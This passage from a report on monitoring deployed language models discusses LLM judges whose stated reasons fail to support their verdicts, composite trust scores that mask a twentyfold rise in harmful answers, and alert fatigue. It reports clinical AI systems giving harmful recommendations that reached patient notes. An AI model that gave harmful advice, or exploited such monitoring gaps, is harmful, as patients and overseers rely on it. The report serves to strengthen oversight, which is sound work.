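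Part of that improvement may come from the judges declaring far more ties when they had to collect evidence first. A tie was the right verdict in most of the experiments, which used two paraphrases of the same summary. The method is still worth trying for groundedness. The judge would copy the relevant sentence from the returns page before choosing a label, and a simple program could confirm that the sentence is on the page.

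A correct verdict can also come with a poor reason. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took cases in which a judge model had chosen the better of two answers, and used another model to check whether the judge's stated reason supported its choice. On difficult cases, the reason supported the choice 44% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 92% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were so small that the range of uncertainty for Gemini ran from 11% to 78%. The checking model was also too strict, rejecting 13% of the reasons a person had accepted.

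Some safety classifiers choose a label first and explain it afterwards, so the explanation can't have influenced the label. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one of these classifiers, ThinkGuard, took 38 ms to produce a label and another 1.45 seconds to write the explanation.

A judge's reason can be useful even if it doesn't explain the score. If the judge writes "the returns page gives 30 days", an employee can check that page. The company should treat reasons as suggestions about where to look, and confirm them before changing anything.

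### Marked text and named rules

Highlighted words such as "60 days" are quick to check against the page, but a scorer can't highlight an exclusion that the assistant left out.

A named rule violation, such as "refund issued without an eligibility check", shows what happened and usually what to fix. But only written rules can be checked this way, and naming one broken rule may not be enough. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family whose application for public housing is refused because its assets are too high. That explanation is true, but the family also owns a suitable home, which separately disqualifies it, so it will be refused again if it only reduces its assets and reapplies.

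Arunkumar V tested how well 20 language models explained why applications were refused under seven sets of rules. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, an applicant who fixed everything mentioned would have been refused again. Judges that checked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations, but a strong judge detected the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The largest commercial models did much better. When there were several reasons for refusal, 92% to 99% of their explanations could lead to approval.

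At the support company, an alert about a refund should list every failed check, because an engineer who is told only that the amount is wrong may correct it and miss that the order belongs to another customer. When the assistant refuses a refund, the judge should assess whether a customer who follows the assistant's explanation would then get the refund.

### Composite trust scores

Some operators may want one number for management. A dashboard might average seven scores, one for each property, with safety scored as the share of answers without harmful content.

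| Property | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.910 | 0.930 |
| Robustness | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Safety | 0.9999 | 0.9980 |
| Fairness | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Privacy | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Transparency | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Explainability | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| **Average** | **0.918** | **0.921** |

The trust score, which averages metrics such as safety and accuracy, has gone up even though harmful answers have risen from 100 to 2,000 a day. Harmful answers are so rare that a twentyfold increase barely lowers the safety score, and a small gain in accuracy changes the average more. The average would still rise even if safety had half the total weight.

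The company should instead set a separate limit for each property and report rare failures as counts. Each limit can cause its own false alarms, so a company with seven limits should require stronger evidence before each alarm than it would with only one.

Choosing a judge by its overall accuracy creates the same problem. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 76%, but when the worse answer left out an important qualification, it chose correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. There were just 30 such cases, so the result could be chance, but a company that worries about answers leaving out exclusions should test judges on those cases specifically.

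### Evidence from live systems

Few developers have shown that their monitoring works in practice. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed in November 2026, 78 present an approach or a tool.

| Evaluation | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Most of the 45 sources are vendors' websites. The evidence is especially thin for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites. One vendor, Sentry, reports that its customers resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster, but doesn't support this with a formal evaluation.

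The evaluations in the review mostly measured detection accuracy, speed and data quality, and rarely examined whether monitoring helped staff make better decisions or improved business results. One of the live evaluations tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and measured the extra refusals and extra computation they caused.

The gap matters because detecting a problem is often easier than finding its cause. Difficulty tracing a fault through a system's components was the most commonly reported problem, described by 31 sources, and few offered a solution. In the support assistant, a wrong return period could come from the page, the search, the model or the instructions. Naveed and colleagues recommend giving each request an identifier that follows it through every component, and introducing faults deliberately to test the monitoring. The company could put an outdated page into a test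 copy of the assistant and time how long an engineer takes to trace the alert to that page.

### A chatbot for Parkinson's disease

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* describes monitoring in a live service for patients. An automated system sorted all 2,035 conversations and flagged 212, and another 28 had negative feedback from users. Experts examined 45 conversations in detail and confirmed five critical events. The team's procedure links each confirmed event to a correction of the system.

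The team also had two clinicians check a random sample of 100 conversations that the automated system had rated good. This is the right way to look for missed failures, but the sample is small. Even if all 100 were fine, up to 3% of the 1,803 conversations with that rating could still contain a critical event. That would be about 54 conversations, far more than the five critical events that the reviewers confirmed.

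The number of flags was manageable because the service was small. At the same flag rate, the support company would have to sort through more than 100,000 flagged answers a day.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many alerts, especially false ones, may start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources reported problems with alert quality or with setting thresholds. Direct measurements of alert fatigue from language model monitors are scarce. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) points out that retrospective studies may not capture alert fatigue, because they don't reproduce the conditions in which clinicians work.

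The closest evidence comes from clinics where a language model checks clinicians' notes and alerts them to possible mistakes. In a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed the model's advice in 1,000 cases with a red alert and considered 92% of it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions were justified in only 28.4% of cases.

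*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics left their notes unchanged in 62% of 1,469 encounters. The model gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. These results show that an operator can't assume people will act on good alerts and reject bad ones. They don't establish whether the clinicians were tired of alerts, were short of time, or disagreed with the advice.

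The workload alone would be a problem for the support company. Reading the 58,500 daily flags from the earlier example at two minutes each would take 1,950 hours, or the full working day of 244 employees.

The company should therefore base the number of flags it sends for review on how many its staff can read. Five reviewers could handle about 1,200 a day. They should see the refund cases and the highest-scoring answers first, plus a few unflagged answers chosen at random. Flags with the same cause should produce a single alert. If the old returns page leads to 300 flagged answers, the alert should name the page and show three examples.

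The company can test for reviewer fatigue by secretly adding known bad answers to the queue. If reviewers catch 90% of them in January and 60% in June, they need fewer or better alerts.

The team should also decide in advance who responds to each alert and how. At the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues, one participant found it unclear what the plan was after a system detected an anomaly. If nobody can write down a response for a metric, such as perplexity, it can stay on the dashboard but shouldn't alert the person on duty.

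### Monitoring by capability instead of task

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, each with its own metrics and alerts. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping the tasks by capability, such as summarisation, translation or answering questions.

They contrast general language models with older medical models. A model trained to predict sepsis in one hospital's patients becomes less accurate as the patients change, so it makes sense to monitor that task for the expected decline. Developers don't train a general language model for any one clinical task or population, so the same decline isn't inevitable. Its performance depends more on prompts, outdated knowledge and how people use it. A weakness in summarising could also affect every task that involves summaries.

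Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write consultation notes and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports of omissions from all three tasks, it finds that they occur when the input is too long. A single change to how it prepares the input fixes the problem in all three.

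To see when combining helps, suppose each task normally produces ten reports of missing information a month, varying by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.2.

| What happens | Rise in one affected task | Rise in the combined count |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks go from 10 to 15 reports | 1.6 standard deviations | 2.7 standard deviations |
| One task goes from 10 to 20 reports | 3.2 standard deviations | 1.8 standard deviations |

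The combined count is better at revealing a shared fault, but it can hide a fault confined to one task, much as a composite score can hide a safety failure. An omission that is trivial in one task can also be dangerous in another. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight, and that nobody has a complete list of capabilities. They want judges to screen all output and people to review the flagged cases, which requires validating the judge for each property it scores. Their hospital example is hypothetical, so the proposal still needs a trial.

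The support company could use both approaches if the same model also summarises complaints for managers and drafts email replies. Combined counts of omissions and unsupported claims would help the company notice a change in the model, but it should keep a separate count and alarm for refunds.
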